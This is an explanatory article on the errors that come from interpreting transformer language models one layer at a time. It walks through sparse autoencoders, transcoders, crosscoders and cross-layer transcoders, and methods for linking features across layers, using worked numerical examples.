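# Errors from analysing a neural network one layer at a time when its computation spans many layers

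## What it means to analyse a transformer one layer at a time

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

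Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations (the numbers each layer produces) represent and how the model computes with them. They usually do this one layer at a time. They pick a layer, run a large body of text through the model, save the activations at that layer, and then train or test a tool on them. Layer-local analysis means any method that researchers fit, read or test at one layer without using the others. This keeps the task small, but a computation can span several layers. A property that the model has computed by layer 5 may still be present at layer 30, perhaps stronger or in another form, and several layers may have contributed to it.

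### The residual stream

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each adds its output to that vector. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

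$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that comes in and $h_\ell$ the vector that goes out. (The equations leave out a normalisation step, which mostly rescales the vector before each part reads it.) This running vector is the residual stream. Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives

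$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

At layer 20, the residual stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and forty contributions, two from each layer so far. Whatever layer 3 added is still part of that sum.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that the information a layer writes therefore stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. Because the stream is a sum, a layer can only delete information by adding its negative. They saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this, which they call memory management. The stream is certainly short of room. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the stream carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

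Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, any two layers are also directly connected, however far apart they are. Multiplying the matrix through which layer 3 writes by the matrix through which layer 20 reads gives what Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights", which measure how much layer 20 picks up of what layer 3 wrote. Layers 4 to 19 don't have to relay it. A layer is a convenient place to take measurements, but it isn't necessarily one step of the computation.

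### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents or computes, such as the text being in French or the current word being a surname. Most tools assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A feature's strength on a given input is then the length of the activation vector along that direction, and the whole vector is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the features present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

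Single neurons would be a simpler unit, but they tend to respond to several kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term interference for the resulting error, in which a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. If only a few features are active at once, the interference is rare and small.

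### The tools and where they look

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main tool for separating features in superposition. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Bricken and colleagues write the reconstruction as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i .$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at the chosen site, $d_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th dictionary entry, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that entry is. $W_e$ is a learned matrix, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry is called a latent. Many papers also call latents "features", and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer that word in *Circuit Tracing* because it suggests a role in computation. It is still worth distinguishing the two terms, because a latent belongs to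 the trained dictionary and may not match anything in the model.

Training minimises the sum of the squared reconstruction error and a penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$ on the latents' activations. Researchers would like to penalise the L0, which is the number of latents active on one input, but a count has no useful gradient for training, so the standard design penalises the sum of the activations instead. This penalty shrinks activations and removes weak signals entirely. If a feature of strength $s$ overlaps no other feature, giving its latent the activation $a$ adds $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$ to the loss, which is lowest at $a = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$.

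A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on activations from one site in one layer. Training does not connect the latents of a layer-2 SAE with those of a layer-3 SAE.

Dictionary size also affects what a latent stands for. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a model with a single layer, so depth could not affect the result. The SAE with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a code that writes binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents there were three, one preferring letters, one preferring digits and one responding to base64 that encodes ordinary text, and with 16,384 there were many more. In this ordinary feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one broad latent into narrower ones. Feature splitting across depth is different because dictionaries at several layers each learn their own latent for the same feature, whatever their size.

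An SAE describes a state. A per-layer transcoder describes a step: it reads the input of one layer's MLP and predicts the output of that same MLP,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h^{\mathrm{in}}_\ell + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad h^{\mathrm{out}}_\ell \approx W_{\mathrm{out}} z + b_{\mathrm{out}},$$

with only a few entries of $z$ active on any input ($\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU). It looks at two points, one on either side of a single MLP. Its target is what that MLP adds to the stream, while an SAE on the residual stream has the accumulated total as its target.

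A linear probe is simpler when researchers can name the property in advance. They label examples, such as true and false statements, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from one layer's activations. High accuracy means that the property is decodable at that layer, whether or not any later layer uses it.

Lenses translate a layer's activations into the model's vocabulary. The logit lens takes the model's last step, the unembedding matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token, and applies it to an earlier layer. This works to the extent that the earlier layer already uses the final layer's format, but representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer, according to the documentation of the software package *Tuned Lens*. The tuned lens, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced, therefore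 learns a matrix and an offset for each layer that bring the translated prediction close to the model's final output. The J-lens computes its translation matrix without fitting it to the output. It averages, over many prompts and positions, the derivative of the final layer's stream with respect to the chosen layer's stream. Each of these lenses reads one layer, but its translation also depends on the last layer.

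Ablation tests whether the model uses something. To remove a direction $w$ at one layer, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and let the remaining layers run. The cut is at one layer and the measurement usually at the output. If performance drops, the direction mattered. If nothing happens the result is harder to read, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

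### Four ways a feature can span layers

Take an invented feature, "this text is a legal contract", in a model with four layers. After each layer its strength in the residual stream is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. A researcher trains a separate SAE on the stream at each layer, with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, so that anything below 0.25 leaves no trace. (The penalty would also shrink the surviving activations by 0.25. Some newer designs avoid this, and the example ignores it.)

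| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in the stream after the layer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Change since the layer before | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Activation of the contract latent in that layer's SAE | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The simplest way for a feature to span several layers is to persist, so that what one layer wrote is still there at the next. Persistence alone would keep the feature's strength constant, so something else must cause the rise, but persistence accounts for most of the strength. Of the 1.0 at layer 4, 0.9 was already in the stream at layer 3. The SAEs at layers 2, 3 and 4 still each contain a contract latent, so an analyst who adds up the latents in the dictionaries, or sums L0 over the layers, counts one feature three times. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues,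 2024) gives a hypothetical case with three features. Two are present at all five layers studied, and the model combines them into a third that is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would yield 13 latents, and a graph of their influences would consist largely of arrows from a feature to itself one layer later.

Now suppose the feature drifts, meaning that its direction changes from layer to layer. It turns by 45 degrees at layer 3 and by another 45 at layer 4, with the strengths as before. Because the stream is additive, layer 4 has to subtract 0.64 along the layer-2 direction and add 0.36 at right angles to it. Each SAE fits the direction at its own layer, so the activations in the table stay the same and no single dictionary looks wrong. But the latents at layers 2 and 4 have a cosine similarity of zero, so an analyst who matches latents by direction will list them as two unrelated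 features. Someone who uses the layer-2 direction at layer 4, as a probe or as a target for ablation, will get a reading of zero and may conclude that the model no longer represents the idea of a contract, just when the feature is strongest. Both analysts fail to recognise the feature after it has rotated, which they could have avoided by comparing the texts on which the two latents fire. How far real features drift has to be measured.

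Amplification is another way to produce the same table. Layer 1 recognises a contract by itself and writes a faint 0.2, which the SAE at that layer does not detect. The later layers only multiply that value, by 2.5 at layer 2, 1.8 at layer 3 and about 1.1 at layer 4. An analyst would place the feature's origin at layer 2 if they used its first appearance, layer 3 if they used its largest increase and layer 4 if they used its highest value. All three answers are wrong, so anyone who wants to know which words activate the feature would be studying a layer that only amplifies it.

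In joint construction, several layers each compute a share of the feature from other information in the stream and add it, for example 0.2, then 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Because the stream is a sum, layer 3 reads almost the same vector as layer 2, and their outputs are added to the same total, so neighbouring layers can act nearly as parallel branches. Lindsey and colleagues think this is quite natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps. When many features share neurons across layers, so that no one layer holds the whole of any of them, this is called cross-layer superposition.

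The residual-stream SAEs have the same activations here as under amplification, so they can't be used to tell joint construction and amplification apart. Lindsey and colleagues leave the same ambiguity open when they discuss features that form gradually over many layers. An intervention can distinguish the two, at least in the invented model. If we remove the 0.2 right after layer 1, the strength stays at zero under amplification because the later layers have nothing to multiply. Under joint construction, the later layers still add their shares, and the strength rises to 0.3, 0.7 and then 0.8.

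Per-layer transcoders get closer to the shares because they model what each MLP adds, but they can miss small ones. If the MLPs do all the writing and the same cut-off of 0.25 applies, only the transcoders at layers 2 and 3 have a contract latent. The analyst misses the contributions of layers 1 and 4, which make up 0.3 of the final 1.0. If ten layers each wrote 0.1, none of the ten transcoders would contain the feature, although it would reach full strength in the stream by the end. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders are dictionaries that researchers train on many layers together, with the aim of gathering such contributions into a single latent.

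## The case for studying all layers jointly

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed training one dictionary on many layers together instead of a separate one on each. Some features may be spread so thinly across layers that no single layer contains them, while others are present at so many layers that they appear repeatedly in separate dictionaries. The proposal was a preliminary note, which they compared to results shown at a lab meeting. By March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at the same company had used this idea to build a full method for tracing a model's computations.

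### Layers as parallel branches

Leave attention aside and take two MLPs in a row, $M_1$ and $M_2$. The stream after both is

$$h_2 = h_0 + M_1(h_0) + M_2\big(h_0 + M_1(h_0)\big).$$

If the second MLP took only $h_0$ as input, the two MLPs would run in parallel, and a single MLP containing both sets of neurons could replace them. The actual computation differs only by the $M_1(h_0)$ inside the last bracket. This term has no effect on a neuron in $M_2$ whose input weights don't respond to $M_1$'s output. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe two layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection through which the earlier layer can influence the later one.

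How freely a model can spread its computation across layers depends on the length of its circuits. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they carry out one task, and its length is the number of steps that must happen in order. Combining "names two parties" and "sets out an obligation" into "legal contract" takes one step, once both features are in the residual stream. A 96-layer model could take that step in any later layer, or do part of it in each of several. Training rewards the model for its predictions, which are the same either way, so there is no obvious reason for all the neurons for one step to end up in one layer.

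Some networks have parallel branches, and when features are spread across the branches, researchers fit one dictionary to all of them. Lindsey and colleagues extend this practice to layers that are nearly parallel.

### A network in which no layer holds the answer

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, described a network in which this kind of spreading is complete. His description is in the discussion below a list of project ideas that he and others at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in July 2024.

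The network receives many true-or-false inputs, of which only a few are on at once. It has to compute the AND of every pair, that is, whether both inputs in the pair are on. With 10,000 inputs there are 49,995,000 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would be very expensive. *Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a cheaper method, in which each neuron checks whether at least two inputs from a random subset are on. It could do so by computing

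$$n_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k \in S_j} x_k - 1\Big),$$

where $S_j$ is the neuron's subset. To find out whether inputs A and B are both on, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other inputs will set off some of these neurons, but they rarely set off most of them. In Bushnaq's version there are only as many neurons as inputs.

This example uses invented numbers to show why the average works. Each neuron's subset includes any given input with a probability of 1 in 10, so about 100 of the 10,000 neurons have both A and B in their subsets. Four inputs are on. The table gives the expected average and, after the ±, its standard deviation over random choices of subsets.

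| Inputs that are on | Average over all 100 neurons | Average over 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and two others | 1.20 ± 0.04 | 1.20 ± 0.19 |
| A and three others, but not B | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.30 ± 0.23 |
| Four others, neither A nor B | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.11 |

With 100 neurons, the cases are easy to tell apart. Bushnaq then assigns each neuron at random to one of the network's MLP layers and divides the residual stream into one subspace for the inputs and another for the answers. Every MLP reads only from the input subspace and writes only to the answer subspace, so no layer changes what a later layer reads. The extra connection between the branches is unused, and the network computes exactly what one big MLP would.

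Suppose there are 20 layers, each with 500 neurons, about five of which are relevant to A and B. The right-hand column of the table then applies to a researcher who studies one MLP. When both inputs are on, the average of the five neurons is always at least 1, but when only A is on, it still reaches 1 about once in 80 times. With four active inputs, almost 40,000 pairs have exactly one input on. Even if every pair had five neurons in the layer, the researcher would find about 500 false ANDs among those pairs, alongside six true ones from other pairs. Roughly one pair in 150 has no neuron in that layer.

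The residual stream is better to analyse because it sums the layers' contributions. Bushnaq expects that an SAE at one position in the stream, anywhere before the last MLP, would still show mostly half-finished values that make little sense. That is plausible for the early layers, where the stream contains only a small part of each answer. It seems too pessimistic for the late layers, since the stream contains about 95% of each answer after 19 of the 20 layers.

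The method extends beyond single ANDs. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the write-up from which the paper grew, mentions a formal proof that small networks can imitate sparse true-or-false circuits of any depth. In October 2024 Bushnaq also co-authored a construction that packs many small networks into one large one, where the parts of a small network can also be spread across the large network's layers. These hand-designed networks show that a network can spread a computation over its layers, but whether training ever produces one that does is still an open question. Bushnaq thinks the most convincing evidence from a real network would be a circuit with variables or operations that nobody can locate in any single MLP.

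### Thirteen latents for three features

The argument from persistence applies even if there is no superposition across layers and every feature is easy to find at every layer where it exists. The hypothetical example by Lindsey and colleagues, in which separate SAEs give 13 latents for three features, also shows how this duplication affects the graph of influences.

In an example with five layers, $L$ to $L+4$, the MLPs at $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine features 1 and 2 into feature 3. When each layer is analysed separately, features 1 and 2 each need four arrows to get from the first layer to the last, and feature 3, which starts at $L+2$, needs two. These ten arrows show only that features persist between layers. Each of the two MLPs adds an arrow from feature 1 and another from feature 2, so only four of the 14 arrows represent computation. The ideal crosscoder has three latents and two arrows,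 from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3.

A crosscoder also shortens the paths between features. In the SAE graph, two routes lead from feature 1 at layer $L$ to feature 3 at layer $L+4$, each four arrows long. They differ in which MLP did the combining, and an analyst has to recognise that both describe the same thing. The crosscoder's graph connects the two features with one arrow.

Lindsey and colleagues accept that training the SAEs separately and merging duplicate latents afterwards might work in theory, for instance by grouping latents that are active on the same inputs. They expect trouble in practice because SAE training is partly random, so two SAEs may divide up the same material differently. One SAE might have a single latent for contracts where the SAE for a neighbouring layer has separate latents for leases and employment contracts, leaving no one-to-one match. A crosscoder does the grouping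 during training.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation for all layers. Write $a^\ell(x)$ for the model's activations at layer $\ell$ on input $x$. The encoder computes the latents' activations from all the layers together, and the decoder rebuilds each layer from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a^{\ell}(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\ell}(x) = W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

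The encoder sums across layers, so a single latent can detect "A and B" in the network of ANDs. The latent can put a weight of 1/100 on each of the 100 relevant neurons, whichever layers they are in, and use an offset of −0.6. Its activation is then about 0.6 when both inputs are on and zero otherwise. Training may not find such latents, because nothing in the design forces an encoder to use more than one layer. According to *fmxcoders*, a later paper, only one or two layers effectively drive the average latent in a standard crosscoder.

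Each crosscoder latent also has a separate decoder vector for every layer, so the contract feature that turned by 45 degrees at layer 3 and again at layer 4 could still be one latent. A crosscoder treats two signals as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all layers but gave each entry a fixed direction, so a feature that turned would have counted as a new one.

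Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert a^{\ell}(x) - \hat a^{\ell}(x) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i} \big\rVert .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors. Without those lengths, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

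Lindsey and colleagues chose the plain sum of a latent's decoder lengths partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. For a latent with a decoder of length 1 at each of four layers, the sum is 4, so the penalty equals the total for four SAE latents with the same activation and decoders of length 1. Joining the latent's decoders into one long vector and using its length, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert W^\ell_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert^2}$, would give only 2, which would make the crosscoder look sparser than the SAEs even though the activations and decoder lengths are the same.

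The plain sum also helps show which layers a feature belongs to. If a latent has a decoder of length 1 at one layer and gains a decoder of length 0.1 at another, the sum rises by 0.1 but the joined length by only 0.005. Small decoders at extra layers therefore add little to a penalty based on the joined length and may remain, while the sum pushes them towards zero. Where neither advantage matters, Lindsey and colleagues think the joined length may be the better choice, because it achieves a given reconstruction error with fewer active latents across the whole model.

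If the penalty is a plain sum, merging four duplicate latents into one does not reduce it, but does free three dictionary entries for other features. This is how crosscoders outperformed separate SAEs with the same total number of latents in an 18-layer model, though the crosscoders needed more computation to train.

### Which layers a latent may read

The crosscoder described so far is acausal, meaning that every latent reads and helps to rebuild all layers. This makes causes harder to trace, because a latent that helps to rebuild layer 3 may be activated by something the model computes only at layer 15. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried variants that respect the order of the layers.

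| Variant | What a latent reads | What it helps to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal crosscoder | All layers | All layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal crosscoder (the CLT) | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

A weakly causal latent still has to reconstruct the activations it reads, whereas a CLT latent only predicts what the model computes from that point on. This difference matters because of an objection to SAEs. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from January 2025, argues that a method that only decomposes activations looks for features that compactly describe their statistical patterns, and these may not be the features the model computes with. Adding more layers does not answer the objection, and an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream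 seems as open to it as an SAE. Transcoders do better here, and the post lists them among the methods that use information about how the model computes.

Another design uses latents that read the residual stream before a single MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. When Lindsey and colleagues tried this, the latents fell into three clear groups: some appeared only before the MLP, some on both sides, and some only in its output. They interpret the last group as newly computed features. One of these responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for individual words of this kind in particular contexts. A dictionary that covers both sides of an MLP can therefore separate what the MLP computes from what was already in the stream, at least for one step.

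None of these MLP-based designs explains attention. Lindsey and colleagues considered three remedies: treating attention as a fixed linear step on each prompt, adding a weakly causal crosscoder for the attention outputs, or replacing the attention layers with something easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues took the first approach, recording each head's attention pattern on a given prompt and holding it fixed. Their graphs can therefore show what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved.

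### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. Ameisen and colleagues define the CLT by

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $a^\ell$ is the activations of the latents that read at layer $\ell$. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, so it avoids the shrinkage that affects standard SAEs. A latent that reads at layer 3 has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each MLP from layer 3 to the last layer. The prediction for the MLP at layer 10 is the sum of contributions from latents at layers 1 to 10.

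The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\big).$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from zero and levels off at 1, and the constant $c$ sets how quickly. A strongly active latent therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the loss however strong it is, so the penalty is roughly $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. The norm in this formula is the length of all the latent's decoder vectors concatenated. One latent that writes to ten layers adds at most $\lambda$, whereas ten separate latents could add up to $10\lambda$. The CLT's penalty therefore favours merging much more directly than the plain-sum crosscoder's, which has no such reduction.

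The many decoders are what shorten the circuits. Lindsey and colleagues imagine a latent that reads at layer 10 and depends on one that reads at layer 1. With separate SAEs, an analyst would have to follow the signal through a latent at each of the eight layers in between. With a CLT, the earlier latent's own decoders already account for what it adds at each layer, so the analyst can "hop back" to layer 1 directly. Call the earlier latent $s$ and the later one $t$. At one token position, the direct influence of $s$ on $t$ through the residual stream is

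$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \Big\langle \sum_{\ell=1}^{9} W^{s,\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}},\; W^{t}_{\mathrm{enc}} \Big\rangle .$$

The sum collects everything that $s$ has written before layer 10, and the inner product measures how much of it lies along the direction that $t$ reads. These are the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues, with nine decoders in place of a single output matrix. Ameisen and colleagues also hold the normalisation fixed and add error terms for whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct. The input to each latent is then exactly the sum of the arrows leading to it, up to the threshold, so an analyst can tell what share of the input came from each source.

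Skipping the relays also makes the analysis more robust. If each of the eight intermediate SAEs had a 95% chance of containing the right latent, independently of the others, the chain would be complete only about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). In the remaining cases, the analyst could not follow it all the way to layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking" and list its lower risk as an advantage of CLTs.

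### Where the account may depart from the model

The developers of these methods do not present the shorter circuits as a literal description of the model. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the hop from layer 10 to layer 1 with the caveat that the resulting causal description probably differs from the model's own. Ameisen and colleagues state that a CLT has a different causal structure from the model it imitates.

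For example, suppose that the four MLPs write the whole contract feature, adding 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. A CLT can reproduce this with one latent at layer 1 whose decoders write those four amounts, and the penalty favours this solution. The reconstruction is perfect whether the model amplifies the feature or builds it jointly. If the first 0.2 is then removed from the stream, an amplified feature stays at zero. In the CLT, however, the feature still reaches 0.8, because the later contributions depend on the latent's activation, which the encoder computed before layer 1 wrote anything. This is correct for joint construction, but it means that a CLT of this kind represents an amplified feature as if several layers had built it independently.

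Experiments that add a feature to the model run into the same problem. An experimenter might add all four decoder vectors at their layers while the model processes a text that isn't a contract. If the model amplifies the feature, its MLPs multiply each addition, and the feature ends at about 2.1 instead of 1.0. Ameisen and colleagues warn against this double counting. They alter the latent's contribution to the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers and prevent those MLPs from reacting to the change.

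A possible real case involves a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart. In per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other in turn from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph did not show this interaction. If the original model works that way, the shorter CLT graph leaves out part of its mechanism.

Crosscoders also provide only ambiguous evidence for cross-layer superposition. Many of the latents that Lindsey and colleagues examined have decoders that grow over several layers and then fade. This pattern would appear if several layers built a feature jointly, but also if later layers amplified an existing feature. They think only further work, ideally an analysis of the circuits, could distinguish the two explanations. The parallel-branches argument is therefore a good reason to look for jointly built features,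 but a latent that grows with depth is not enough to establish that one has been found.

Lindsey and colleagues see each move, from neurons to SAEs and then to crosscoders, as taking researchers further from the model as it literally is in exchange for descriptions that people can follow. Adding correction terms for the reconstruction error makes the simplified version predict exactly the same activations as the model at every layer, but it may compute them differently. They find it plausible that the gain in clarity is worth this departure from the model. Ameisen and colleagues likewise prefer CLTs on practical grounds, and say that the rest of their method would still give useful insights with per-layer transcoders or even the model's own neurons.

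## The case for per-layer tools and for the model's own neurons

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens circuits by representing the computation in a different causal order from the model's own. Researchers who want to keep the model's order can train a separate dictionary at each layer and link the latents afterwards, or study the model's neurons or weights without dictionaries.

### Linking separate dictionaries

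A latent in a layer-3 SAE depends only on the residual stream at layer 3, and everything between layers 3 and 4 is the model's own computation. If a researcher removes the latent's contribution and lets the model run, the change at layer 4 is the model's real response. But the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 list their latents in unrelated orders, so the researcher needs a map between the two sets of latents.

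Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, built such maps from the dictionaries' weights alone, without running any text through the model. Their method, SAE Match, gives each latent at layer $A$ exactly one partner at layer $B$. With $d_i$ for a latent's decoder vector, it looks for the pairing $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \big\lVert d^A_i - d^B_{\pi(i)} \big\rVert^2 .$$

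The lengths of the vectors add the same total to this sum under every pairing, so the best pairing maximises the sum of inner products $\langle d^A_i, d^B_{\pi(i)}\rangle$. Standard algorithms for assignment problems can find it. Balagansky and colleagues usually included the encoder weights too, although the decoder weights alone worked about as well.

The vectors in the stream grow longer with depth, which can distort the comparison. In the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used, the decoder vectors have similar lengths at every layer, and the growth shows up in each latent's activation threshold $\theta_i$. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiply each latent's decoder vector by $\theta_i$ and divide its encoder weights by $\theta_i$. The SAE's output stays the same, but the matching compares vectors at roughly the size they have in the stream.

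Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, and had a language model compare the written descriptions of matched latents. In the first layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning. The share began to rise after layer 10, and from there a latent's matches stayed similar in meaning for about five layers. The poor matches in the first layers may be partly due to differences in how many latents were active in each layer's SAE. The average ranged from 59 to 141 per token across the first five layers, and when they chose SAEs with closer averages, the matches predicted the next layer's activations better.

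They also tried to skip a layer by encoding the stream before it, reordering the latents according to the map and decoding with the next layer's SAE. Beyond layer 10, this did little harm to the model's predictions. However, reconstructing the earlier stream with its own SAE and passing that on, without any matching, worked at least as well. The test therefore shows mainly that neighbouring late layers have similar streams, and is only weak evidence about whether the map is right.

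One-to-one pairing also fails when two dictionaries divide the same material differently. If one contract latent corresponds to two narrower latents at the next layer, it can be paired with only one of them, and the other is paired with an unrelated latent.

### Tracing where a latent came from

Some of the same researchers dropped the one-to-one rule a few months later. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, start from a latent in the stream after a layer and look for its closest relatives in three other dictionaries: one for the stream before the layer ($R$), one for the output of the layer's MLP ($M$) and one for the output of its attention ($A$). If $f$ is the latent's direction and all vectors have length 1, the score for each place $P$ is the highest cosine similarity,

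$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \big\langle f,\, d^{(P)}_k \big\rangle .$$

A high $s^{(R)}$ alone suggests that the layer passed on an existing feature. If $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ is also high, the MLP or attention probably changed the feature. If only $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ is high, the feature may be new. If all three are low, the method doesn't explain the feature. The threshold for a high score varies by layer.

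For example, the invented contract feature with drift has strengths of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 after the four layers, and its direction turns by 45 degrees at layer 3 and again at layer 4. At layer 3, the MLP has to cancel part of the old direction and write the new one. The vector it adds has a length of 0.65 and a cosine of 0.84 with the new direction. In this example, attention writes nothing and unrelated latents never score above 0.1.

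| Contract latent after | $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ | $s^{(A)}$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | New, from the MLP |
| Layer 3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.10 | Existing, changed by the MLP |
| Layer 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Existing, changed by the MLP |

Laptev and colleagues link neighbouring layers into a chain, which they call a flow graph. In the example, this solves the drift problem. The latents at layers 2 and 4 have a cosine of zero, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the latent at layer 3, so the chain connects them. The reading for layer 2 is still wrong, because the SAE at layer 1 missed the faint signal already there.

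The scores also can't distinguish amplification from joint construction, because the MLPs write the same vectors in both cases. Removing the earlier latent can distinguish them, and Laptev and colleagues did this on Gemma 2 2B. They sampled active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18, removed the contribution of each latent's closest relative and checked whether the latent switched off. Removing a random one of the five closest relatives switched the latent off much less often, so the cosine does carry information about causes. Removing one relative had less effect when others were also active.

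Laptev and colleagues also used the flow graphs to steer the model. To keep it from writing about physics, they weakened related latents at many layers, which worked better than weakening only the latents they had started from. They suggest that several small changes disturb the stream less than one large change.

### How much does randomness in training matter?

Lindsey and colleagues raised the randomness of SAE training as an objection to linking. Two SAEs trained on the same layer may learn different features, so a missing match between layers 5 and 6 doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the model.

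Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them between runs. SAEs with the standard penalty on activations were more consistent between runs than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents.

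In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the developers of SAE Match, studied which latents disappear between training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as present in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

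This split affects how many chains are complete. Suppose a chain has to continue through five more dictionaries. If every latent had an independent 75% chance of reappearing at each step, 24% of the chains would be complete ($0.75^5$). If the same three quarters of the latents always reappeared and the rest never did, 75% would be complete. The GPT-2 result is closer to the second case, but it comes from retraining at one layer, and real chains are also affected by changes between layers.

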